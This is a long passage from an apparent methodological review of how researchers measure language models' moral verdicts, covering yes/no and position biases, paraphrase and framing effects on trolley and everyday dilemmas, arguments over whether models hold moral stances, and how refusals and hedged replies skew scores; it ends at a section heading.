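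A model that always answers "no" has p(+) = 0 and p(−) = 1, which gives a stance of 0 and a bias of −1. A model that answers at random also has a stance of 0, but its bias is 0.

The third step was to print the answers in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". Suppose the bias is −0.6 when "yes" comes first and −0.2 when "no" comes first. The average, −0.4, is the word term, because the effect of print order cancels out. Half the difference, −0.2, is the position term. Its negative sign means that position pulls the model towards the last answer.

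With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost every question on these dilemmas. Its bias under the usual "yes or no" was −0.91, close to the lowest possible value. The word term was −0.70, which leaves about −0.21 for position.

The exact size is uncertain. Huang could use only sets in which the model gave a readable reply to all four combinations of verb and order, which was 43% of the sets for Sonnet 4.5. If the model tended to answer some dilemmas more readably than others, the −0.91 could be off in either direction, though only a large distortion would bring it near zero.

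### Verdict attachment

The word term still combines a pull towards the word "yes" with a pull towards the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with arbitrary labels. The model reads the same question about approving or opposing, but answers "A" for yes and "B" for no in some trials, and the reverse in others. Crossing the two verbs, the two meanings of "A" and the two print orders gives eight versions. A pull towards the letter "A" or towards the first answer favors the affirmative verdict in half of them and the negative verdict in the other half. Averaging over all eight therefore cancels both pulls, and any remaining excess of affirmative verdicts is verdict attachment.

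The table gives the results for every configuration in which the model answered without reasoning. Verdict attachment is the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones. The table gives the size of the label and position effects but not their direction.

| Model (summer 2026, no reasoning) | Verdict attachment | Label effect | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
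| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.05 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.26 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +0.42 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

With A/B labels, Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment almost disappears, although those figures come from only 11 dilemmas. With "1" and "2" as the labels and all 18 dilemmas, it is −0.13, still a small fraction of −0.91. The model's "no" answers therefore depended mostly on the word "no" and its position, and much less on any reluctance to affirm.

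GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its bias was only −0.08 on ordinary yes/no questions, so a researcher who flipped the question would have judged it consistent. When it answered with letters, its bias toward the affirmative answer was +0.42, and the bias was almost as large with plus and minus signs (+0.39) and numerals (+0.38). Combined with the stance Huang measured in the same test (−0.28), the +0.42 implies that Luna answered affirmatively about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of the utilitarian option and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed it. It would therefore count as 57% utilitarian if asked only about approval, but 15% if asked only about opposition.

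Luna's lean towards affirming may have barely shown in the ordinary yes/no question because only the lettered format brings it out. In that format, the model has to choose "yes" or "no" and then translate that answer into a code. A bias towards the word "no" could also have cancelled the lean in the ordinary question, but that is hard to reconcile with Huang's test using real answer words as labels. When Huang varied what those words stood for, Luna's bias ran in the opposite direction to the Claude models', apparently towards the affirmative word.

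A steady lean towards affirming has little effect on the measured stance, z. It raises p(+) and lowers p(−) by similar amounts, so it mostly cancels out, as do the effects of word and position. Luna's z and its graded rating correlated at 0.92 across the dilemmas. The lean is a more serious problem in studies that ask every question in the same direction, and in robustness checks that treat a small gap between two yes/no wordings as proof that the format has no effect.

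### Why bias is largest near a tie

An average over 18 dilemmas depends on which dilemmas are chosen. A small push can change a model's answer only when the model is close to indifferent, so almost any model would look consistent on a set of easy dilemmas.

Huang models this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends:

- p(+) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))
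- p(−) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the graded stance on the dilemma. The susceptibility, m, is how far the form of the question shifts the model along the stance scale, up in one version and down by the same amount in the other. The decisiveness, s, sets how sharply the answers change as the stance moves away from zero, and a smaller s means a more decisive model. The parameter s is separate from temperature, which was the same in every trial while s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

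The table works out the bias for two invented models that are equally susceptible, with m = −0.2.

| Stance on the dilemma (θ) | Bias if s = 0.2 | Bias if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | −0.46 | −0.96 |
| +0.4 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| +0.8 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

The values in both columns move towards zero as the stance gets stronger. The decisive model appears unbiased on most dilemmas, but its answers reverse almost completely on a tied one. Two researchers who tested this model on different dilemmas could therefore correctly report biases of −0.02 and −0.96.

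A near-zero average can thus have several explanations, which the fitted values help distinguish. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any susceptibility should have been visible, but its fitted susceptibility to answer words was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on just three. Its average was near zero because it clearly favored one option on the other 15, and because a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first answer partly offset each other. For Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting, s was so small (0.03) that the model's susceptibility could not be determined from the data.

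Huang's main text calls GPT-5.4 mini genuinely robust, which seems too generous. The interval around −0.03 runs from −0.12 to +0.09, which does not rule out a moderate effect, as Huang's supplement concedes. The same configuration also had a verdict attachment of +0.22 on the lettered questions, so it is steady only across changes in answer words and print order.

If m and s describe the model and not the particular dilemmas, they should predict its behavior on new dilemmas. Huang tested this once, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before looking at any of the yes/no answers.

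| Claude Haiku 4.5, ten new dilemmas | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Word term | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position term | −0.37 | −0.32 |

These averages are close partly because errors cancelled. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The theory's general claim, that biases are large near a tie and small elsewhere, has better support than its fitted numbers.

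### Whether "oppose" is the opposite of "approve"

All of these calculations assume that approving and opposing are complements, so that a consistent respondent who says "no" to one must say "yes" to the other. This is doubtful in ordinary English, since a person who is torn about assisted suicide might truthfully say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it. The formula would give that person a bias of −1.

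Huang gives three reasons to think that the "no" answers do not reflect such honest neutrality. First, when the models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of replies committed to one course. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to a tie on nearly every dilemma, yet their word terms were −0.70 and −0.03, so being near a tie does not by itself produce repeated "no" answers. Third, the tendency to answer "no" fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced the words. The third reason is the most persuasive, because a neutral respondent would still give the negative answer to both questions, whatever labels were used.

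The assumption is harder to defend for verdict attachment, where the model affirms both that it approves and that it opposes, because a person with mixed feelings might do the same. A better test would replace "oppose" with a question about the alternative course, since a person can partly approve and partly oppose signing an order but cannot both sign it and leave it unsigned. Huang ran such a test on three configurations, rewriting the whole question so that "yes" supported one course in the first version and the alternative in the second.

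| Measure (no reasoning) | "Approve" and "oppose" | Whole question rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, yes/no bias | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, yes/no bias | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, word term | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment with letters | +0.42 | +0.13 |

With the rewritten questions, the lean towards "no" became stronger in the two Claude models, so the looseness of "approve" and "oppose" cannot have created it. Luna's verdict attachment fell by more than two thirds, to a level that Huang could no longer distinguish from zero, and a lean towards "no" appeared on the plain yes/no questions, where there had been almost none. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna answers questions about approval and opposition, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a general trait of the model. On the rewritten questions, which more closely resemble those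 of Cheung and colleagues, Luna has the "no" bias that they found in most of the older models.

Huang's conclusions rest on at most 18 independent dilemmas, however many times each question was repeated, and all of them are familiar stories that the models may have seen in training. Huang's simulations suggest that the 95% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Some format effect is still beyond reasonable doubt, since 139 of the 276 estimated effects had intervals that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about 14. After a stricter correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear effect. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting.

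## Paraphrase and framing

A change of wording is harder to interpret than a change of order because it can change the moral question. For example, a person could sensibly answer no to "Should I push him?" and yes to "Is it permissible to push him?" Before calling a changed answer a measurement artifact, a researcher has to show that both wordings express the same moral question.

Two wordings ask the same question if they give the same morally relevant facts and a consistent person's answer to one determines their answer to the other. Surface edits, such as swapping synonyms, reordering clauses or adding a remark about the weather, pass this test. A change of speech act keeps the facts but asks for something else, such as advice ("Should I?"), a verdict on the act ("Is it permissible?") or what the model itself should do ("Should you?"). A change of moral content alters the facts, for example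 by making the victim a relative. If a verdict flips after a surface edit, the flip is an artifact. A flip after a change of speech act may be correct, and whether a flip after a change of moral content is correct depends on which moral theory one holds.

Researchers who rewrite hundreds of dilemmas need to check that each rewrite changes only the wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has one of the more careful checks. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts with instructions to keep every number, every physical fact and the order of the options. Two other models then separately judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task, read naturally, and differed enough in wording to rule out a near-copy. The 262 rewrites that passed produced no statistically reliable shift in any of the four models tested.

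### A reported "utilitarian turn"

The best-known dispute over wording began with psychologist Joshua Greene's hypothesis that people's utilitarian judgments go with cool deliberation and their deontological judgments with emotion. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether language models become more utilitarian as their logical abilities grow. They compared two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps first.

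Each model received each dilemma 1,000 times, in separate requests with default settings. The prompts named the dilemma without describing it: "You know the Footbridge Dilemma. Should I push the person off the bridge?"

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
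| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues called this a utilitarian turn. Excluding refusals, o1-mini endorsed the push in 60% of its replies and GPT-4o in none. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap on these prompts, since it is at most about three percentage points with 1,000 replies. But repeating one sentence a thousand times measures only the response to that sentence. Pfeffer and colleagues said they had not varied the prompts to test for consistency.

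### The same dilemmas in other words

In March 2026, Himmelreich reran the study with both the original prompts and altered ones. He used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3 because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. The original prompts gave a similar pattern, with GPT-4o answering Yes to the trolley case 30.3% of the time and o3-mini 100%. But GPT-4o-mini, which does no reasoning before it answers, said Yes 99.2% of the time, which doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning makes the difference.

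He then tried other wordings, with 100 requests for each. The tables show the percentage of Yes answers.

| Trolley prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (named, "Should I pull the lever?") | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Original, with "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Case described in full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Described, with "No or Yes" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
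| Named, "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Named, "Should you?" | 38 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Named, "Should I NOT?" (Yes = leave the lever) | 1 | 91 | 0 | 0 |

| Footbridge prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (named, "Should I push?") | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Original, with "No or Yes" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Case described in full | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
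| Named, "Is it morally permissible?" | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

(GPT-4o's 14% on the original trolley prompt is lower than the 30.3% of nine days earlier, for reasons that belong with changes over time.)

On the trolley case, Himmelreich concludes that all four models share a utilitarian default, and that GPT-4o's refusals and evasions had hidden it. Much of the evidence fits this conclusion. When he spelled the case out, GPT-4o answered Yes every time, in both orders. On the negated question it gave a definite answer only 56 times, and 55 of those answers were to pull the lever.

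The "Should you?" row fits less well. GPT-4o gave a clear answer there 97 times out of 100, so refusals could hide little of a utilitarian default, yet it said No more often than Yes (59 to 38). It also said No slightly more often on the original prompt (17 to 14), so refusals can't be the whole explanation. Naming the problem without describing it may have contributed, since some of GPT-4o's evasive replies asked which version the user meant. A full description supplies those facts, so it changes more than the wording. That makes the described version the better test of how GPT-4o responds to the lever case, and it supports Himmelreich's conclusion about that case better than his appeal to equivalent reformulations does.

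GPT-4o-mini's answers are weaker evidence against the link between reasoning and utilitarian answers than they first appear. The model nearly always answered Yes to the original prompt, but it said Yes to leaving the lever alone almost as often. GPT-4o's answers are stronger evidence against the trolley finding.

The footbridge finding partly holds across wordings. GPT-4o never answered Yes in 400 requests over four wordings, and it answered No at least 97 times out of 100 for each wording. The two reasoning models endorsed the push more often, but how much more often depended on the wording. For o3-mini, the share of Yes answers ranged from 2% to 71%. A study that used only the original wording would have found almost no difference in how often o3-mini and GPT-4o answered Yes.

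### "Should" and "permissible"

If a person should push the man, then pushing him is permissible, but pushing him can also be permissible when it is not what the person should do. A consistent respondent should therefore say Yes to "Is it permissible?" at least as often as to "Should I?", and perhaps far more often.

GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge satisfies this condition. Taken literally, its answers mean that one may push the man but need not, and should not be advised to. This position is consistent but odd, because the usual reason for allowing the push is that it saves more lives, and on a utilitarian view the same reason makes pushing a duty. Himmelreich writes that it is unclear what to make of this model. The change of word alone is not enough reason to classify the jump as an artifact.

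The data also do not show that the model holds the permissive view, because a habit of saying Yes to questions about permissibility would produce the same 92%. Asking whether it is permissible *not* to push would not distinguish the two, since both predict a Yes. Better questions would be "Is it wrong to push?" and "Am I required to push?", because a model with the permissive view should say No to both.

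There is some reason to doubt that models often consider an act permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, one of them about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". These statements can't both be true, but both are false if robbing the store is optional, so a model could coherently disagree with both. Human coders read 198 of the replies and found only one that called the act permissible but not required. The prompts never offered that answer, which may have lowered the count, but the result suggests that models seldom take this position unprompted.

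If nobody takes the middle position, the rates of agreement with the two statements should add up to 100%.

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1–4 billion parameters) | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models mostly disagreed with whatever statement they were given. Group averages hide a wide spread between models. GLM-4.6 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 each came within about one point of perfect coherence. The averages also hide large differences between wordings on individual dilemmas. In the robbery case, the US models agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2% of the time.

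Even so, the agree/disagree answers alone overstate the effect of framing. In 26 of the 198 coded replies, the reasoning contradicted the agree/disagree answer above it. When the coders judged each reply as a whole, the estimated share supporting the act was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a much smaller change than the small models' agree/disagree answers suggest.

The reasoning models in Himmelreich's footbridge table seem to break the rule that whatever one should do is permissible, but this may be because the prompts presented the case differently. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini answered Yes to "should" 71% of the time and o3 did so 43% of the time. The "permissible" prompts only named the case, and the models answered Yes 53% and 9% of the time. When the "should" prompts also only named the case, the rates were 2% and 5%, below the "permissible" rates, as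 the rule requires. Himmelreich did not test a full description followed by "Is it permissible?", which would settle the question.

For o3, at least, the description of the case seems to have mattered more than the verb. Among replies that gave a definite answer, 11% were Yes on the original prompt, 9% on the "permissible" version and 61% on the version that spelled out the case. That last version states as fact that the man's body will stop the trolley. A model that treats this as doubtful has a decent reason to answer No, even if it is utilitarian.

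### Which edits matter in everyday dilemmas

Trolley cases are so familiar that a model may respond to the name rather than the details of the case. Stories from ordinary life avoid this problem and can be edited in many more ways. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also drew on. Gemini 2.5 Flash made eleven altered versions of each post, and four models from 2024 and 2025 assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

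Three edits made surface changes, such as adding a sentence about unusually warm weather. Six added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two changed the point of view, either by retelling the story in the third person or by removing forum-specific phrasing from a first-person account. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the unedited post. The last column shows how often three runs on the unedited post did not all give the same verdict.

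| Model | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Point of view | Disagreement with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had about as much effect as random variation. That is a little generous. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. If a model gives a stray verdict 3% of the time, three runs will disagree nearly 9% of the time, while one new run will differ only about 3% of the time. A like-for-like baseline would be lower than 8.3%, and GPT-4.1's surface rate is well above even the published baseline. So surface edits probably had some effect, though a small one.

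The persuasive cues differ because they add evidence. If most people who heard the story thought the narrator overreacted, that might be a reason to think so too. Some of the effects look less like flattery than one might expect. For example, when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong, the models blamed the narrator slightly more often, by 1.9 points.

The 24.3% for point of view may not be purely an artifact, even though the events are the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a retelling can change who seems to be acting, how clear their intentions are and how close the reader feels to them. The wording of the question also changed. The forum asks whether the narrator is "the asshole", while the first-person rewrite asked "Am I at fault?" People can be at fault without being "the asshole", so some verdicts may have flipped because the question was different.

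A cleaner test is to describe the same conflict from each party's side and check whether the model sides with both narrators. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model did this in 45.3% of cases. Training made its verdicts stable when the presentation order changed, but it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases. Stability under one kind of edit is therefore poor evidence of stability under another.

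The placement of the instructions affected the verdict about as much as the point of view did. On a sample of unedited posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate block of text that developers use to set a model's task. The verdict changed in 22.5% of cases.

### Comparing wording with content

A flip rate of 8% is easier to judge when compared with how often the same model changes its decisions after something morally important changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) makes this comparison using clinical cases where a patient's values bear on the choice of treatment. The researchers reworded each value phrase at five levels of intensity, changing from about a fifth of the words to all of them. As a control, they reversed the phrase's meaning, so that a patient who preferred treatment A now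 preferred B. Three frontier models changed their decisions in fewer than 9% of trials after rewording, compared with 3% when the same case was run again, but far more often after the reversal. The difference between rewording and rerunning was not statistically significant, though wording may still have a small effect. The much larger response to the reversal shows that the decisions tracked the patients' values.

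Sauter and Schirmer's Contextual MoralChoice, a set of 302 base scenarios and 585 variations on them, tests only changes in content. On average, the models responded most to an explicit benefit of breaking the rule, which moved the human participants least. A model's agreement with people on the base scenarios also did little to predict whether it would shift in the same places as they did. Both facts count against reading the shifts as noise, since noise would not favour one kind of content. They also mean that a model can match human answers on the base scenarios and differ from them once a detail is added.

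In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans gave nine frontier models simulated jobs in which they had to decide, for example, whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for legal review. They wrote five paraphrases of each of three scenarios, tested each paraphrase at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. At one level of stakes, switching paraphrases alone changed one model's rate of acting by 99 percentage points.

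Some spread would appear by chance. To remove it, they subtract the variance expected from sampling from the variance between paraphrases:

- variance due to wording = s² − p(1 − p)/n

Here s² is the observed variance of the rates across the paraphrases, p is their average and n is the number of runs of each. Suppose five paraphrases, run 100 times each, give rates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. Then s² is 0.00625 and the sampling term is 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025, which leaves 0.00375 for the wording. That is a standard deviation of about 6 points, although the raw rates span 20 points. Chance could not explain a 99-point spread, because it would usually spread five rates by about 12 points at most.

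*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found that wording had almost no effect on the verdicts of five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged ten dilemmas, each worded two ways, and gave the same verdict on nine or ten of the ten pairs, with reasoning on or off. Ten pairs is a small sample, so the true agreement rates could be some 20 points lower.

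Differences between the studies help reconcile these results. The 99 points are the worst case among many combinations of model, scenario and stakes, whereas Madur's nine out of ten is an overall rate. The workplace scenarios also make both courses of action defensible and require the model to act under time pressure, sometimes against its instructions. In a long scenario, there are also more places where a paraphrase can accidentally change how strong an order seems. Libert and colleagues held the facts and numbers constant, but a reader would want the kind of independent check described above before calling the whole 99 points an artifact.

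### From unstable answers to "no moral stance"

Some researchers draw a much larger conclusion from results like these. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, called the original ChatGPT highly inconsistent as a moral advisor. A summary of their work by a German research institute, bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, goes on to say that the system has no basic moral stance, since consistency is a precondition of ethical action. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

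1. The model gives different verdicts on wordings that put the same moral question.
2. Anyone who has a stance on a moral question gives the same verdict however it is worded.
3. So the model has no stance on that question.
4. What holds for the tested questions holds for moral questions in general.
5. So the model has no moral stance.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* makes the strongest recent version of this argument, without any claim about what goes on inside a model. It argues that a system can be aligned with a set of values only if its verdicts depend solely on the relevant features of a case. None of the nine models met this condition across all three scenarios, and Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Wasson and colleagues similarly argue that nobody is entitled to say a model weighs moral values if no ranking of wrongs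 fits its choices. By their more lenient test, 36 of the 60 sets of choices they collected each fit a single ranking, including 10 of the 12 from GPT-5.2.

Premise 1 holds only with the distinctions drawn earlier. It is true of many models when edits change only the surface wording, but the larger swings often come from edits that change the speech act or the facts, and those swings do not support it. The chemical leak and the forum narrators who are judged right whichever side they are on are better evidence for the premise than GPT-4o-mini's 92%.

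Premise 2 is false as it stands, because people don't meet its standard and nobody concludes that they have no moral views. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), in reviewing the difficulties of such research, notes that people judge a bad deed less harshly when they have just read about a worse one, and that stressing gains instead of losses shifts their decisions. Wasson and colleagues point out that people reverse their moral choices when the framing or order changes. Krügel and colleagues themselves remark that ChatGPT's users often hold contradictory moral beliefs.

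The comparison with people rebuts a demand for perfect consistency, but a defender of the argument can still say that a stance requires verdicts about as steady as a person's. Some models would fail that weaker test too. In Cheung and colleagues' everyday problems, a change of wording shifted every model's answers at least twice as much as it shifted people's.

Step 4 is weak because instability is concentrated in certain cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that edits flipped a model's verdict about twice as often on posts where its verdict varied a lot between identical runs. Disagreement between models is also concentrated: Madur's five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios and agreed little better than chance on the other 21. A model may have no settled view on close cases but a very settled one on others, as GPT-4o did on the footbridge case. Even a 99-point swing can occur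 in a close case, because if a model almost always gives the answer it slightly favors, a small change in the prompt can reverse nearly all its answers.

This reply is circular if "close" just means "the sort of case where the answer flips", because instability then clusters in close cases by definition. The claim is informative only when researchers measure closeness separately from the flips, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did by comparing flips with a run they had left out of the uncertainty score.

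Step 3 has a further gap, because a model can have a stance even when its responses are biased, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy still responds to weight. Huang relied on this in using paired questions to recover a model's lean on a dilemma. In the lever case, GPT-4o's results of 55 out of 56 on the negated question and 100 out of 100 on the described one point the same way, although the two questions required opposite words to express that lean.

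The opposing view is that a model holds no verdict before someone asks, but builds one each time from the story, the narrator's voice and the instructions. An average over wordings would then describe the researcher's choice of wordings as much as the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva come close to this view when they write that narrative form and task structure help to produce the judgments, and they doubt that benchmarks measure stable dispositions. Himmelreich speaks of a utilitarian default but adds that establishing a model's ethical commitments would require stable responses and an understanding of its mechanisms, both of which are hard to obtain.

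Prompting experiments can't easily decide between these accounts, because a model that builds its answer afresh might build the same one every time and look just like a model with a standing disposition. They can test whether a tendency estimated from one set of wordings predicts the answers to a new set. If it does, it is useful to call the tendency a stance, whether or not the model assembles it on the spot. GPT-4o's refusal to endorse the push would have passed this test in March 2026, but its answers on the lever would have failed it if the estimate had come from the original prompt.

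## Refusals, hedged answers and scale midpoints

When Himmelreich reran the original trolley question, GPT-4o answered Yes in 30.3% of its 1,000 replies and No in 20.7%. The other 49.0% were non-responses, meaning they committed to neither option. The same replies can make GPT-4o look mostly utilitarian or mostly not, depending on how a researcher treats the non-responses.

How often a model fails to answer depends heavily on the question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), a study of bias, the same version of GPT-4o abstained on at most 0.4% of questions in any format. Gemma 2 9B, an older open model, abstained on 99.2% of direct yes/no questions, but on only 3.4% when the cues were presented as an easy puzzle. Most of the newer models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, almost always answered.

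### What a non-response may mean

A **policy refusal** declines the question outright, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that request." It is usually a safety response produced by the model's training or by an external filter. Pfeffer and colleagues thought restrictions on violent content were the most likely cause of the refusals in their data. In the same data, Himmelreich found 28 replies in which o1-mini mistook the footbridge question for a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services. It never did this with the trolley question. Such replies don't show whether the model would trade one life for five, so for a moral score they are missing data.

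A **request for details** is also missing data, but the researcher may have caused it by leaving the details out, as when GPT-4o asked which trolley problem the user meant. The researcher can fix this by supplying the details and asking again. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, counts pointing out a flaw in the question as the desired reply when the question has no direct answer.

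A **balanced discussion without a verdict** is harder to interpret. Pfeffer and colleagues accept that the model may be acknowledging real moral ambiguity. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) argues that indecision can be a meaningful outcome in itself, and found that language models expressed it far less often than people did. But a model may also give a balanced discussion because its developers trained it not to take sides, whatever it would choose if pressed. Asking the question in another form can help distinguish these explanations, since an undecided model should then split its answers. GPT-4o did not split its answers when the prompt described the lever case in full.

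A **scale midpoint** is a valid answer, so software that looks for refusals will not catch it. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet to rate actions from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). In one scenario, a hospital director could take a young man off a ventilator to save five other patients. Sonnet rated this 4, which the researchers called more neutral. ChatGPT gave a 4 to a less direct option, reducing the man's oxygen, and they interpreted that rating as acceptance, although they counted only ratings of 5 and above as acceptance for the human participants.

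A middling rating for one option also doesn't mean that the model is neutral between the options, because only the difference between their ratings shows its preference. Sonnet rated disconnecting the young man at 4 and doing nothing at 2, so it favored disconnecting him.

Many replies fit more than one of these descriptions. One of GPT-4o's trolley replies included an apology for not giving a yes or no, a request for more details, a list of the deaths under each option, and a conclusion that the choice depends on one's ethical perspective.

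### The same replies under different rules

The table applies several common practices to GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley replies from March 2026. "Evasion" here means any reply that engages with the question without answering it.

| Treatment of non-responses | Utilitarian rate |
|---|---|
| Keep them as a separate category | 30.3% |
| Count them as choosing to do nothing | 30.3% |
| Drop refusals, keep evasions (narrow definition of refusal) | 35.1% |
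| Drop refusals, keep evasions (broad definition of refusal) | 53.7% |
| Count each as half a Yes | 54.8% |
| Drop refusals and evasions | 59.4% |
| Assume every one would have been a Yes | 79.3% |

The two definitions of refusal come from Himmelreich's comparison of two classifiers. The classifiers differ on replies that open with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't" and then discuss the dilemma. The narrow classifier, which he designed to match the original study, counts these replies as evasions, while the broad one counts them as refusals.

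| GPT-4o, trolley, March 2026 | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| No | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Evasion ("other") | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| Refusal | 13.7% | 43.6% |

Switching classifiers moves 299 replies from one kind of non-response to the other and doesn't change any Yes or No. Himmelreich concludes that the choice of classifier doesn't affect his main findings, which is true of his Yes and No rates. But it would matter a great deal to anyone who drops refusals and keeps evasions, as Pfeffer and colleagues did in their graph of the results. On these replies, doing so gives 35.1% with one classifier and 53.7% with the other.

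Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate of Yes answers to safety refusals. This explanation fits the broad count, in which refusals make up 43.6% of replies, much better than the count in his main analysis, in which they make up 13.7%.

Dropping non-responses assumes that the missing answers would have split the same way as the answers the model gave. If a model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have endorsed killing someone, perhaps because such an endorsement triggers a filter, dropping the refusals makes it look less utilitarian than it is. It looks more utilitarian than it is if it tends to refuse when it would otherwise have said No.

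Another practice is to repeat the question until the model gives a valid answer. Samway and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts, and most of their models needed fewer than two on average. They report that many apparent refusals were failures to follow the required format. Retrying is a sensible fix for those failures as long as they are unrelated to which option the model would have chosen.

When a model is refusing, retrying hides the refusals but doesn't remove the bias. At GPT-4o's non-response rate of 49%, ten independent attempts would leave fewer than one request in a thousand unanswered (0.49¹⁰ ≈ 0.0008). The score would be about 59.4%, the same as if the researcher had dropped the non-responses, but the data would look complete. Samway and colleagues avoid part of this problem by publishing how many responses each model had given after each attempt.

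Retrying corrects one problem with dropping non-responses, which is that dilemmas the model answers more often get more weight in the pooled score. Suppose a model always answers dilemma A and chooses the utilitarian option 90% of the time, but answers dilemma B only 10% of the time and chooses the utilitarian option in 10% of those answers. If the researcher asks each equally often, drops the non-responses and pools the rest, there are ten answers to A for every one to B, and the score is 83%. Retrying until both dilemmas have the same number of answers gives 50%. Calculating the rate for each dilemma separately and averaging the two also gives 50%, without any retries.

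When the model replied that an AI has no moral preferences, Barabadi and colleagues instead sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. This gets answers in cases that would otherwise be missing. But the model is now answering a different prompt, which includes its refusal and a demand to choose. It may pick whichever option looks safest or comes first, and a score that combines these answers with those given without a follow-up hides any such effect.

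### How far the missing answers could move the score

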